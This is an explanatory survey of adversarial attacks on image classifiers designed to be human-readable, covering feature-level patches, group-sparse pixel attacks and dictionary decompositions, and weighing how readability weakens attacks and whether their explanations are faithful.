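# Adversarial attacks designed to explain a model's failures, not only to cause them

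## What an explanatory attack is, and why readability can weaken it

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input or internal state that makes the model fail. In the best-known version, a faint pattern is added to a photograph that an image classifier had labeled correctly, and the classifier then gives a wrong label with high confidence. Security researchers study attacks because someone might use them. Other researchers use them for diagnosis. An attack locates a failure, and if a person can describe what the attack changed, the description may reveal something about what the model relies on.

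Nobody can give such a description for most attacks. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) made two small patches, each meant to change a classifier's answer from "bee" to "fly". They optimised one pixel by pixel, and it looks like noise. They made the other with an image generator, and it shows coloured circles. A person learns little from the noise except that the classifier can fail on bees. The circles suggest a hypothesis, that the classifier treats a bee next to round, brightly coloured things as evidence for a fly. Anyone can test this by pasting a photograph of such things next to a bee. This test is a copy/paste attack, in which someone pastes one natural image into another to cause an error they have predicted.

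Researchers tried to learn from adversarial attacks before they designed attacks for that purpose. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, generated 500,000 adversarial images and looked at which ones activated individual neurons. One neuron seemed to detect bird heads in ordinary photographs. It also fired for adversarial images of quite different objects, most of which the network now mislabelled as birds, but not for adversarial images that did show birds. Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, tried to describe the effect of an attack in words. When an attack made a classifier label a painted bunting as a herring gull, a second system that predicts named attributes switched from "red belly" and "blue head" to "white belly" and "white head". Both studies used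 ordinary attacks and interpreted the results afterwards. Later researchers began to make readability part of the search for an attack.

### The terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified so that a model in use misclassifies it or otherwise misbehaves. This definition follows the glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The budget is the limit on the size of the change. It may cap the largest change to any pixel, the length of the change as a vector (its norm), the area of a patch, or the number of tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each part of the input, giving how fast the model's error rises as that part changes. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, repeatedly uses the gradient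 to take a small step that raises the error, then brings the change back within the budget if it exceeds it.

Some attacks alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input, rather than the input itself. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and researchers often model it as a direction in the space of activations. In superposition, a model stores more features than the space has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

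A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to take the mean activation over responses that show the behaviour and subtract the mean over matched responses that lack it. The user then multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it while the model runs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines the limits of this practice.

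A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that approximates an activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary entries and z is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes large coefficients. Researchers hope that a person can name what each entry represents, but SAEs aren't directly trained for this.

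Soft prompts, for text models, are sequences of optimised vectors that go before the input and need not match any real words. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) used them to adapt a language model to new tasks without changing its weights. An attacker can also optimise them to make a model fail. Vocabulary projection replaces such a vector with the nearest word vectors, or uses them to describe it.

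A trojan is a flaw that someone plants in a model so that a chosen trigger causes a chosen wrong output. Attackers prefer triggers that nobody notices. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used recognisable triggers instead. Because they had planted the trojans themselves, they knew which trigger caused each wrong output and could check explanations against it.

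An adversarial probe is any optimised change to a model's input or internal state that people use to learn about the model. (In this field, "probe" can also mean a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations.) A success-only attack is optimised only to make the model fail, within a budget. A readable attack is optimised under a restriction or penalty meant to let a person name its parts.

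### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for the input, δ for the change, L for the model's error and ε for the budget. A success-only attack solves

maximise L(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This is the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. One step of their projected gradient descent moves every pixel by a fixed small amount α, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

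next x = Π[x + α · sign(∇L(x))],

where Π brings the result back within the budget. Many researchers turn the problem round and look for the smallest δ that produces a wrong answer. Either way, the formula has no term for meaning. If a meaningless change raises the error a hair more than a meaningful one, the meaningless change wins.

An attack chosen only for success is usually hard to read, and the reason is visible even in a model with no hidden parts. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Let m be the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. If the budget allows a change of ε to every input, the best attack moves each one by ε in whichever direction pushes the total the desired way. The total then shifts by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of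 inputs even though each change stays small. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6 per cent of the digits wrong. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate to 99 per cent. For this model the attack is exactly optimal and anyone can inspect every weight, yet the pattern of changes bears no recognisable relation to the difference between a 3 and a 7. The attack uses every change that helps, however slightly, and hundreds of slight changes together don't form a feature that a person could name.

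Readability enters as a further condition. Let R be the set of changes that a person could describe. The problem becomes

maximise L(x + δ) over all δ in R with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

R might contain the patches that an image generator can produce, changes confined to a few blocks of an image, sequences of real words, or sums of at most three dictionary entries. R is a stand-in for what people can describe, and some choices of R are much better stand-ins than others.

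### Three ways to impose readability

A hard restriction keeps the search inside R throughout, which guarantees the form of the result. If the rule is "at most three dictionary entries", the result will contain no more than three, and a person can list them. But someone has to choose the parts beforehand, and the search will never find a failure that depends on anything else.

A penalty allows any change but lowers the score of unreadable ones. The search maximises L(x + δ) − λP(δ), where P measures how unreadable the change is and λ sets how much that counts against the gain in error. Casper and colleagues combined a penalty with the generator to make their 2021 patches. The basic penalty discourages fine-grained texture, and optional terms push the patch to look realistic and to resemble some definite class of object other than the target. The result may still be unreadable, because a large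 enough gain in error can outweigh the penalty. λ also has no natural unit, which makes two penalised attacks awkward to compare. They also report that optimising for several goals at once, such as disguise and robustness to transformations, generally gave less successful attacks and more of them to sift through.

The remaining option is to run a success-only attack and then decompose the result into readable parts. Gulshad and colleagues did this with attributes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) does it with SAEs that expand 768 activations into a dictionary of 49,152 entries. The experiment also runs the attacked images through the SAE's reconstruction to confirm that the model still gets most of them wrong. This is a sensible precaution because the reconstruction could filter out the part of the attack that causes the errors.

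Decomposing an attack doesn't weaken it, because the attack itself is unchanged, but the resulting description may be long and hard to read. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), images attacked by projected gradient descent activated 2.8 times as many SAE features as clean images at the last stage of an image classifier. A one-step attack, which is usually weaker, left the number there almost unchanged. So the stronger attacks, which one would most like to explain, may also have the longest lists of parts. Keeping only the largest entries shortens the list, but the shorter list describes a different and probably weaker attack.

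Unlike those three approaches, an attack can put the readable condition in its goal. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, attack rules such as "anything red and octagonal is a stop sign". They search for an image in which the network's internal concept detectors register "red" and "octagonal" but its final output is something other than a stop sign. The broken rule is readable because it is stated in plain words, though the change to the pixels can still be noise.

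Counterfactual explanations are also closely related. They are altered inputs that show what would have had to be different for the model to give another answer, and ideally each one changes a single concept, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). A readable attack on an image can look much the same. The two differ mostly in purpose, since the attacker wants a wrong answer, whereas a counterfactual that adds a smile to a face should change the answer to "smiling".

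### Why the best readable attack cannot be stronger

With all else equal, adding a readability restriction cannot strengthen the strongest possible attack and may weaken it, because the unrestricted search can also use every readable change within the budget. Dankworth and colleagues prove the matching result for their rules, that adding a concept condition never enlarges the set of outputs that count as a successful attack.

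Restricting a search to readable patches cannot raise the true maximum strength of an attack, but nobody computes true maxima for a large network, and a limited search may well find a stronger attack with the restriction than without it. When Casper and colleagues compared seven ways of making patches, the pixel-by-pixel method was the least effective at fooling the classifier, even though any patch a generator can draw is also an arrangement of pixels. They compared only patches that the classifier did not itself label as the target class, so the ranking is for disguised attacks. The generator probably gave the search a space that was easier to search.

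A readable attack that beats an unrestricted one thus shows that the unrestricted search missed a stronger attack. It is only weak evidence that the model is especially vulnerable to readable changes. A simple fix is to start the unrestricted search from the finished readable attack and keep the best change found along the way, so that the result cannot be weaker than the readable attack.

How far ordinary searches fall short probably depends on the kind of attack. For small changes spread over a whole image, Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent 100,000 times on each of five images and found that the final errors clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concede that better solutions could exist, but methods that follow gradients seem unlikely to find them. The solutions they found were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees from one another. This is mildly encouraging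 for readable attacks, since a model with many different and almost equally strong failures might have one that people can describe. But it also makes it harder to treat a single attack as the explanation of why the model is fragile.

### A worked example of the price

Suppose the model's error responds linearly to changes and the readable parts form an orthonormal dictionary, meaning that the entries have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A change can then be written as coefficients a₁, a₂, … on the entries, and the gradient as coefficients g₁, g₂, …. The error increases by a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …. If the change may have norm at most 1, the squares of the a's sum to at most 1. The best choice makes the a's proportional to the g's, and the increase is then the length of the gradient, √(g₁² + g₂² + …). If the attack may use only some entries, the same formula applies to those entries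 alone, so the best k entries are the k whose gradient coefficients are largest in absolute value.

For a gradient with coefficients 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the squares sum to 20, so the full attack gains √20, or about 4.47. For a model with 100 coefficients all equal to 1, the full attack gains 10.

| Entries allowed | Gain with 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | Share of full gain | Gain with 100 ones | Share of full gain |
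|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 67% | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 3.61 | 81% | 1.41 | 14% |
| 3 | 4.12 | 92% | 1.73 | 17% |
| All | 4.47 | 100% | 10 | 100% |

Limiting the attack to three entries reduces its gain far more when the model's sensitivity is spread evenly than when it is concentrated in a few entries. The evenly sensitive model needs 85 entries to reach 92 per cent of the full gain, and a list that long explains very little. Goodfellow's digits are closer to the evenly sensitive case if we treat the pixels as the dictionary.

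The loss of strength can also be measured by how large the restricted attack must be to match the full one. A three-entry attack needs a norm of about 1.08 in the concentrated case and about 5.8 in the even case. This measure is useful when every attack succeeds, because any loss then shows up only in the size of the change, not in the success rate. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which groups neighbouring pixels partly for the sake of explanation, reports a success rate of 100 per cent on two standard image collections.

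Success rates can hide or exaggerate how much an attack is weakened by limiting it to three entries. If the first model's answer flips once the error has risen by 4, the full attack and the three-entry attack both work, so the limit appears to make no difference. If the threshold is 4.3 instead, the three-entry attack fails, even though its gain is still only 8 per cent smaller.

How much readability weakens an attack also depends on the kind of budget. If each coefficient can be anything up to 1 in size, with no limit on the total, the gain is the sum of the coefficients used. Three entries then achieve a gain of 7 out of a possible 10 in the concentrated case and 3 out of 100 in the even one. Readability weakens an attack more under this kind of budget because changing one entry leaves no less of the budget for the others.

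In the same example, keeping only the three largest parts of the full attack after the search gives a gain of 3.80. Scaling those parts up to use the whole budget again raises the gain to 4.12, exactly the hard-restriction result. So in this simple setting, restricting the attack before or after the search gives the same gain, provided the shortened attack is rescaled.

The figures above are a guide for very small changes and get less reliable as the budget grows, because real models are not fully linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave almost linearly around a given input, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the network is less linear along the attack's direction than along a random one.

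Learned dictionaries are not orthonormal either. An SAE normally has many more entries than the activations have dimensions, so the entries must overlap. The squared coefficients then no longer sum to the squared length of the activation, and picking the largest coefficients need not give the best combination. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that more than one set of entries may represent the same activation unless the overlaps are small or the dictionary meets a similar condition.

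Choosing a dictionary that contains the gradient's own direction also trivially eliminates the loss in attack strength. That one entry gains the full 4.47, but nobody can say what it means. A small loss is therefore useful only if the dictionary's entries are readable.

### Whether the explanation is true

Every readable attack raises two questions that have to be answered separately: how much the restriction weakened the attack, and whether the explanation is true. The second question is about faithfulness, the degree to which the readable description accounts for what the attack does to the model.

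The optimiser set every detail of the patch with the coloured circles, so the classifier may be responding to the shades or the faint texture inside the circles rather than to the circles people see. In 2021 Casper and colleagues asked whether such attacks work through their interpretable qualities or through "hidden motifs", and the 2023 benchmark paper repeats the warning that only further testing can settle the question. Even a hard restriction to recognisable images does not remove the doubt, because those images can still contain many details that people don't recognise.

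Changes to activations have a version of this problem too, because their descriptions depend on the names people have given to directions or dictionary entries, usually after looking at ordinary inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a feature people can describe well may not be one the network uses. The name given to Dong and colleagues' bird-head neuron fit ordinary inputs but not adversarial ones, which are the inputs an explanatory attack needs it to fit.

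A description can be correct and still mislead. In the worked example, the two entries with coefficient 2 are interchangeable, because pairing either with the largest entry gives a gain of 3.61. Two researchers could therefore publish different but accurate two-part explanations of the same model, depending on how their software breaks ties. The problem is much worse in the evenly sensitive model. The three chosen entries do raise the error, but any three of the hundred would raise it equally, and a reader could not tell that from the list.

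## Attacks limited to a few regions of an image

The simplest way to make an attack on an image readable is to limit how much of the image it may change. In the earlier notation, R then contains every change to only a few pixels, or a few connected groups of pixels. This method doesn't require guessing which objects or textures matter to the model. After the attack, a person can mark the changed pixels on the image and see which parts of the picture they cover.

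Limiting the number of pixels isn't enough to explain a failure, because the search usually scatters them, and scattered dots rarely match anything that has a name. Very tight limits also often make the attack fail. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, report that changing one pixel fooled a classifier on 35.2 per cent of images from CIFAR-10, which contains small colour pictures in ten classes. On ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, changing three pixels worked on 20.5 per cent. Other researchers have tried limiting the number of groups of changed pixels.

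### A penalty on groups of pixels

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, divided each image into small squares, 2 by 2 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 13 by 13 for ImageNet. Their penalty adds up the length of the change in each square:

P(δ) = ‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + …,

where δᵢ is the part of the change inside square i. This makes concentrated changes cheaper. A change of length 2 inside one square has a penalty of 2. If the attack spreads it equally over four squares, each part has length 1 and the whole still has length 2, but the penalty is 4.

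The attack minimises f(x + δ) + γ‖δ‖² + τP(δ), where f measures how far the attacker's chosen wrong label trails the leading one, and γ and τ are weights. Every pixel must also stay in its valid range, and no value may move by more than ε. Ordinary gradient descent copes badly with this problem, because the penalty has a sharp corner where a square's change is zero, which is exactly where most squares should end up. Xu and colleagues used a solver called the alternating direction method of multipliers. It keeps four copies of the change, gives each copy one easy job, and gradually forces them to agree. Each round goes as follows:

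1. One copy shrinks the whole change by the factor ρ/(ρ + 2γ), where ρ sets how strongly the copies pull on each other.
2. Another copy clips every value to the permitted range.
3. A third copy deals with the squares. It multiplies a square's change, of length ℓ, by 1 − τ/(ρℓ), or sets it to zero if that factor is negative. With the suggested τ = 2 and ρ = 1, a length of 5 becomes 3, and a length of 1.5 becomes exactly zero.
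4. The last copy takes a gradient step towards fooling the classifier while staying close to the other three.
5. The solver records how far the copies still disagree and uses this to correct them in the next round.

Steps 1 to 3 are independent and can run in parallel. After the search, a refinement step drops the smallest changes, fixes the set of pixels that may change, and optimises those pixels again without the group penalty. The refinement succeeded for 73 per cent of the attacks.

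Xu and colleagues compared their attack with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong attack designed only to make the model fail, which looks for the shortest change to the image. Both attacks succeeded on every image when the target label was random. The counts below are of colour values, and each colour pixel has three.

| Images | Values changed, Carlini–Wagner | Values changed, structured | Length, Carlini–Wagner | Length, structured |
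|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,956 | 487 | 0.347 | 0.353 |
| ImageNet | 263,140 | 52,328 | 0.679 | 1.06 |

Grouping thus added almost nothing to the length of the change on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the structured attack needed a change 56 per cent longer. It also still altered about a fifth of the image, which is a large area for an attack meant to be limited to a few regions. A version with overlapping squares reduced the length on CIFAR-10 to 0.328, below that of Carlini–Wagner, so here too the unrestricted search had missed a shorter change.

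Xu and colleagues also deleted the smallest changes from finished Carlini–Wagner attacks until these attacks altered as few values as the structured ones. Only 6.7 per cent still worked, so the largest changes were rarely enough on their own.

### Counting the groups instead

The 2018 penalty grows with the size of the change, even within a square that the attack has already altered. A stricter measure of "few regions" would add a fixed amount for each altered region, regardless of the size of the change inside it. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) uses this measure, counting the groups whose change is not zero. Each group's contribution to the count jumps from 0 to 1 when its change becomes nonzero and is flat everywhere else, so the gradient can't guide the search.

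*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* introduces an attack called ATOS that smooths the jump. Each group contributes

1 − exp(−‖δᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

For a group whose change has length 0.1, the function equals 0.005 when σ is 1, about 0.39 when σ is 0.1, and almost 1 when σ is 0.01. The search starts with a large σ, where the function behaves much like squared length and is easy to minimise, then lowers σ in stages, usually by half each time. By the end, a faint change adds as much to the total as a strong one, so the search favours leaving most groups unchanged and altering the rest freely. Rounding to real pixel values then removes changes that are nearly zero.

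The groups in ATOS are overlapping windows, and the overlap makes the changed pixels cluster. The CIFAR-10 settings use windows of 4 by 4 pixels that move one pixel at a time, so a pixel away from the border lies in 16 windows. Changing two distant pixels therefore activates 32 windows, while changing two neighbours activates only 20.

Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2025), in *GSE*, grow regions differently. Whenever their search changes a pixel, it lowers the penalty for changing nearby pixels, and after some rounds it fixes the region and looks for a small change inside it. They also count connected clusters, which is closer to what a reader needs to know than the number of pixels. On ImageNet photographs, their attack changed an average of 1,629 pixels in about 8 clusters, few enough for a person to inspect, against 7,265 pixels in about 15 clusters for the 2018 attack. But when the attack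 had to produce a chosen label, the hardest of ten labels took 21,675 pixels in 23 clusters, and restricting the regions did little to make a change that large readable.

### Starting from a dense attack

Lin and colleagues argue that earlier sparse attacks changed too many pixels to be interpretable. They first run a standard attack that alters nearly every colour value by up to 4/255 of its range. Then they learn a weight for each alteration, with a penalty on the number of weights above zero. Like the count of groups, this number jumps when a weight rises above zero, so they replace its gradient with a narrow bell-shaped curve.

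On ImageNet, the attack reached a 100 per cent success rate with an average of 57 changes, against 164 for the best earlier method that also reached 100 per cent. Lin and colleagues call the changed values pixels, but their percentages show that they are colour values, since 57 is 0.04 per cent of the 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224 image. The final changes can be much larger than the initial 4/255, because the last step can increase each one up to the distance between the original value and the nearer end of its range. A mid-grey value can therefore become black or white.

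### Why the success rate stays near 100 per cent

| Attack, any wrong label | Images | Model | Average change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOS, groups | CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 15 pixels | 100% |
| ATOS, groups | ImageNet | ResNet152 | 666 pixels | 100% |
| GSE | CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 42 pixels | 100% |
| GSE | ImageNet | ResNet50 | 1,629 pixels | 100% |
| Lin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 44 colour values | 100% |
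| Lin and colleagues | ImageNet | VGG-16 | 57 colour values | 100% |

The success rates are a poor measure of how much harder an attack becomes when it has to be readable, partly because of how the searches work. When ATOS fails on an image, it starts again with more weight on fooling the classifier and relatively less on sparsity. A method that relaxes its own restriction until it succeeds will nearly always succeed, and the added difficulty appears instead in the number of pixels it changes.

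The other reason is that the change within each region can be any size, or nearly any size. In a linear model with equal weights, moving k pixels across their full range shifts the total as much as moving all n pixels by ε, provided that k = εn. If ε is 0.01, one pixel in a hundred is enough. Against ResNet152, the version of ATOS that minimises the number of individual pixels changed needed 98 when it could change them by any amount, and 739 when it also had to keep the changes faint. Requiring the pixels to form connected groups raised the count from 98 to 666, even with no limit on the size of the changes.

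None of this guarantees success against a robust model when the number of pixels is fixed. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) examines attacks that may set each chosen pixel to any value. It reports that a well-known random search failed on 35 to 61 per cent of images when the models had been trained against sparse attacks. Sadiku and colleagues' attack fooled an adversarially trained ResNet50 (one trained on attacked images) 98.5 per cent of the time, but it needed 14,246 pixels, almost nine times as many as on the ordinary version.

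### Where a model is sensitive and what it responds to

Xu and colleagues measured interpretability by comparing their attack with a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influence the model's output. Their score is ‖B(δ)‖ / ‖δ‖, where δ is the change to the image and B keeps only the part of δ inside the marked area. The score equals 1 when the whole change lies inside that area. Using a map of the regions that support a class, they reported an average of 0.77 for their attack and 0.65 for Carlini–Wagner over 500 ImageNet examples. Squared, these scores correspond to 59 per cent and 42 per cent of the change's squared length falling inside the marked area.

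It's hard to see what a person learns from this score, which depends on how much of the image the map marks. A change spread evenly over the whole image would score 0.71 against a map that marked half of it. A second map that Xu and colleagues used has a worse problem, because it comes from the model's own gradients. It marks pixels that would raise the target label's score and lower the true label's, which are the pixels a gradient-based attack is designed to find. In the linear worked example, the three-entry attack would score a perfect 1 against a map of the three largest gradient coefficients, even if nobody could say what the entries meant. The papers on ATOS and GSE also rely on this gradient-based score. Casper and colleagues gave saliency tools a harder test by using planted trojans.

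Even a perfect map would show only where the model is sensitive. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of bird classifiers, whose heatmaps usually highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species. These nearly identical maps don't show whether a colour, a texture or the shape of a body part determined the classification. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) warns that people then guess the reason and may be wrong.

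Knowing where an attack changed an image also doesn't tell us which feature affected the classifier. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, changes to a goose's head make the classifier label the image "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse. The classifier might be responding to the head's colour, the outline of the beak or some fine texture that the attack added. Someone could distinguish these by changing the head's colour and shape separately and checking the label each time.

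Unlike a heatmap, an attack proves that changing this region is enough to change the model's answer. But the model may not have relied on the region to recognise the goose, since an extreme change can also introduce evidence that no ordinary photograph contains.

Lin and colleagues go further and sort the changes into two kinds. In a photograph of a candle, altered so that the classifier labeled it "toilet tissue", they saw "obscuring noise" over the wick and "leading noise" inside the shape of a toilet roll. They present this as the first interpretation of how such changes mislead a network, though Xu and colleagues had already described attacks that suppress the true object's region and promote the target's. The distinction is plausible, but the evidence for it consists of heatmaps for individual images, which can't establish that leading noise adds features of toilet tissue.

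A direct test would measure whether people understand the model better afterwards. *CRAFT* (2022) describes such a test for a method that shows which concept the model detects and where. The method made explanations significantly more useful to people in two of three scenarios.

### Object parts and counterfactuals

One argument for group attacks is that the groups often match parts of objects. When Xu and colleagues' attack caused a handwritten 4 to be classified as a 3, it made the largest changes where the strokes of a 3 would be. In another example, an ostrich was classified as a "unicycle", and the altered region followed the shape of a unicycle's frame. These changes are more informative than a map because they have a recognisable shape as well as a location.

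*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* reports that, on models trained to resist attacks, ATOS replaced important regions of the image with visible features of the new class, so the altered image could serve as a counterfactual explanation. It also reports that on ordinary models the changes aren't meaningful to the human eye.

Much of the readability may therefore come from the robust training. Grouping probably contributes something, since another group attack produced noise-like changes on the same robust models, but that comparison uses only two photographs. A readable image change found by attacking a robust model explains that model, but an ordinary classifier with the same labels may depend on quite different features.

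Work on counterfactuals offers stricter ways to connect a region with a meaning. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) replaces a region of one photograph with a region of another and requires both to show the same part, such as a head, so the replacement consists of natural pixels and has a name. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024) fixes the region before the search begins, because scattered changes make it easy for people to see whatever they already believed. If someone marks the goose's beak in advance and a thorough search finds no successful change inside the mark, that counts against the idea that the beak matters. If the search picks the region and a person names it afterwards, the search hasn't tested that name.

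## Attacks made of recognisable image features

Marking the changed region of an image does not show which feature inside it mattered. Another way to make an attack easier to interpret is to restrict what the change can depict. In the earlier notation, R becomes the set of images that a generator can produce. A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers into an image. If it was trained on photographs, much of what it produces is something people can name, such as fur or a wheel.

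Casper and colleagues built their 2021 attack from recognisable image features. They were inspired by the ringlet butterfly, whose wings have eye-like spots that stun predators. These spots are easy to describe, and they work on different observers and against different backgrounds. The researchers wanted attacks on classifiers that were as easy to describe and as general, because an attack that works on only one photograph reveals little about how the classifier will treat others.

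### How the search works

The generator, BigGAN, builds a picture in stages, from a coarse layout to the final pixels. The attack changes the numbers at one of the internal stages. The later stages then turn those numbers into something that still looks like a picture. The search repeats five steps:

1. The generator draws a square patch from the altered numbers.
2. The program distorts the patch at random, for example by blurring it, rotating it or shifting its colours.
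3. It pastes the patch at random places into a batch of photographs, where it covers a sixteenth of each image.
4. The classifier labels the photographs, and the program computes a loss. The loss is low when the classifier gives the attacker's target class and the patch meets the readability conditions.
5. The program uses the gradient to adjust the altered numbers so that the loss falls.

Write δ for the change to the generator's numbers, x for a photograph, t for a distortion and l for a location. Let a be the finished image that these four produce, C the classifier and y the target class. The search chooses δ to minimise the average, over many choices of x, t and l, of

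L_class[C(a), y] + L_reg(a).

The first term is the cross-entropy, −log of the probability that the classifier gives to y. It equals 0.69 when that probability is one half and about 6 when it is 0.0024. The search averages over many photographs, places and distortions, so the patch can't depend on the details of any one of them. Researchers call an attack universal if it works on any photograph.

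The second term makes the patch readable. Let p be the patch, cut back out of the finished image and enlarged. Then

L_reg(a) = λ₁·TV(a) + λ₂·F(p) + λ₃·H(p) − λ₄·T(p),

where the λ's are weights. TV, the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so it discourages fine noise. The other three are the optional "disguise" terms.

F makes the patch look realistic. It is large when a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated pictures from photographs, classifies the patch as generated.

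H is the entropy of a second classifier's output for the patch. It is zero when that classifier puts all its confidence in one class and about 6.9 when it spreads its confidence evenly over 1,000 classes. Minimising H makes the patch look like some definite class, without specifying which one.

T, the second classifier's cross-entropy for y, keeps the patch from looking like the target. Because T is subtracted, the optimisation favours patches to which that classifier gives a low probability of being y.

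The patch is disguised so that people can learn from it, since a patch that makes a classifier answer "fly" by showing a fly reveals no mistake. But the last term conflicts with the first, because the patch has to look like the target to one classifier and not to the other. The search can do this legitimately by finding a feature that suggests the target only in context, as coloured circles do next to a bee. It can also exploit differences between the two classifiers. Casper and colleagues used networks trained to resist attacks as the second classifier, which gave patches that were easier to interpret. Ordinary networks respond to fine patterns that such robust networks largely ignore, so the disguise terms may reward the kind of hidden pattern that makes an explanation false.

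Changing a patch's size is another way to avoid the conflict. One patch with the target class "pufferfish" clearly looks like a crane to a person who sees it alone, and the network also classifies it as a crane. But its colours and markings are rather like a pufferfish's. When the patch is shrunk to fit into a photograph, the details that make it look like a crane may fade before those colours and markings do.

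The 2021 work also tested two alternatives to square patches. One changed a single area of a generated scene. The other cut out the most altered tenth of a generated scene's pixels and pasted that irregular shape elsewhere. Square patches generally worked best.

### Seven versions compared

To find out which components mattered, Casper and colleagues attacked a ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, with seven versions of the patch attack. One used the generator and all three disguise terms. Four others each left out one of these components. Another used the generator without any disguise terms, and the last optimised pixels directly, also without disguise terms. For each version, they drew target classes at random until they had 250 patches that the network did not label as the target. They then averaged the network's confidence in the target over 100 photographs per patch.

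The pixel patches were the weakest of the seven at fooling the network, and their rate of successful disguise was the third-lowest. The search that produced them kept the penalty on fine noise and started from a picture made by the generator, which some of the patches still faintly resembled. A search from random pixels would probably have given even less readable results.

Some versions were better than others at both attacking and hiding, but among the rest, the better-disguised attacks were weaker. Optimising for several goals at once generally weakened the attacks and made them slower to produce. Dropping the discriminator seems to have done little harm. Patches from the version without it and from the full version looked the most realistic by one measure, how confidently a third network assigned them to a class. That measure is a poor substitute for asking people, and the only human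 judgement in the comparison was the researchers' own impression that the full version gave the best disguises.

The baseline was ordinary photographs of the target class, shrunk to the size of a patch and pasted in. Mean confidence in the target was 0.0024 with these photographs and 0.0018 with crops from their centres, compared with 0.001 if confidence were spread evenly over 1,000 classes. A small picture of the right object therefore barely affects the classifier, while an optimised patch of the same size can change its answer. This shows how strong the patches are, but it also gives a reason to suspect that a patch that merely hints at the target owes its strength to something other than what people see in it.

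The patches still worked after printing, which would probably destroy very delicate patterns. The researchers printed the 10 strongest of 100 new disguised patches and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a toaster. The mean confidence in the target was 0.312, down by less than half from the digital versions. The standard deviation was 0.318, about as large as the mean, so the effect varied widely between photographs. A typical patch would presumably do worse, since only the strongest were printed.

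The researchers also optimised patches against a group of other networks and tested them on the ResNet50. Many failed, but a sizeable fraction reached a mean confidence above 0.1. A patch that works on a network it was never optimised against is less likely to depend on one network's quirks, although networks can share hidden weaknesses as well as visible ones.

### The bee and the traffic light

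Casper and colleagues made patches, without the disguise terms, that were designed to make a classifier mistake a bee for a fly. The patches contained coloured circles, and to test the effect of these, they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier's label changed from "bee", with 55 per cent confidence, to "fly", with 97 per cent.

The photograph has coloured circles like those in the patches, and it fooled the network even though no optimiser had adjusted its pixels to do so. If the patches worked only through a hidden pattern, the photograph should have failed. Its success is therefore evidence that the visible circles help cause the error. This is stronger evidence than the patches alone provide, because the researchers had to use their interpretation of the patches to predict that the photograph would work.

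The strength of the evidence depends on how many predictions the researchers tried. They allowed up to ten natural patches for this attack. If each had a one-in-ten chance of working for some unrelated reason, at least one of ten would work about 65 per cent of the time. They also displayed results for the 6 photographs, out of 50, on which the pasted object raised the target's confidence most, which shows that the error can happen but not how often. Finally, a person chose the motif and the object to represent it, and someone else might have interpreted the same circles as balloons and pasted in a bunch of those instead.

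The classifier might respond to the colours of the traffic light's lamps, their shape, or the dark casing around them. Pasting in a traffic light with grey lamps, and then coloured balls without a casing, would help to show which of these matters. The original classification was also easy to change, since the classifier had not been very confident that the image showed a bee.

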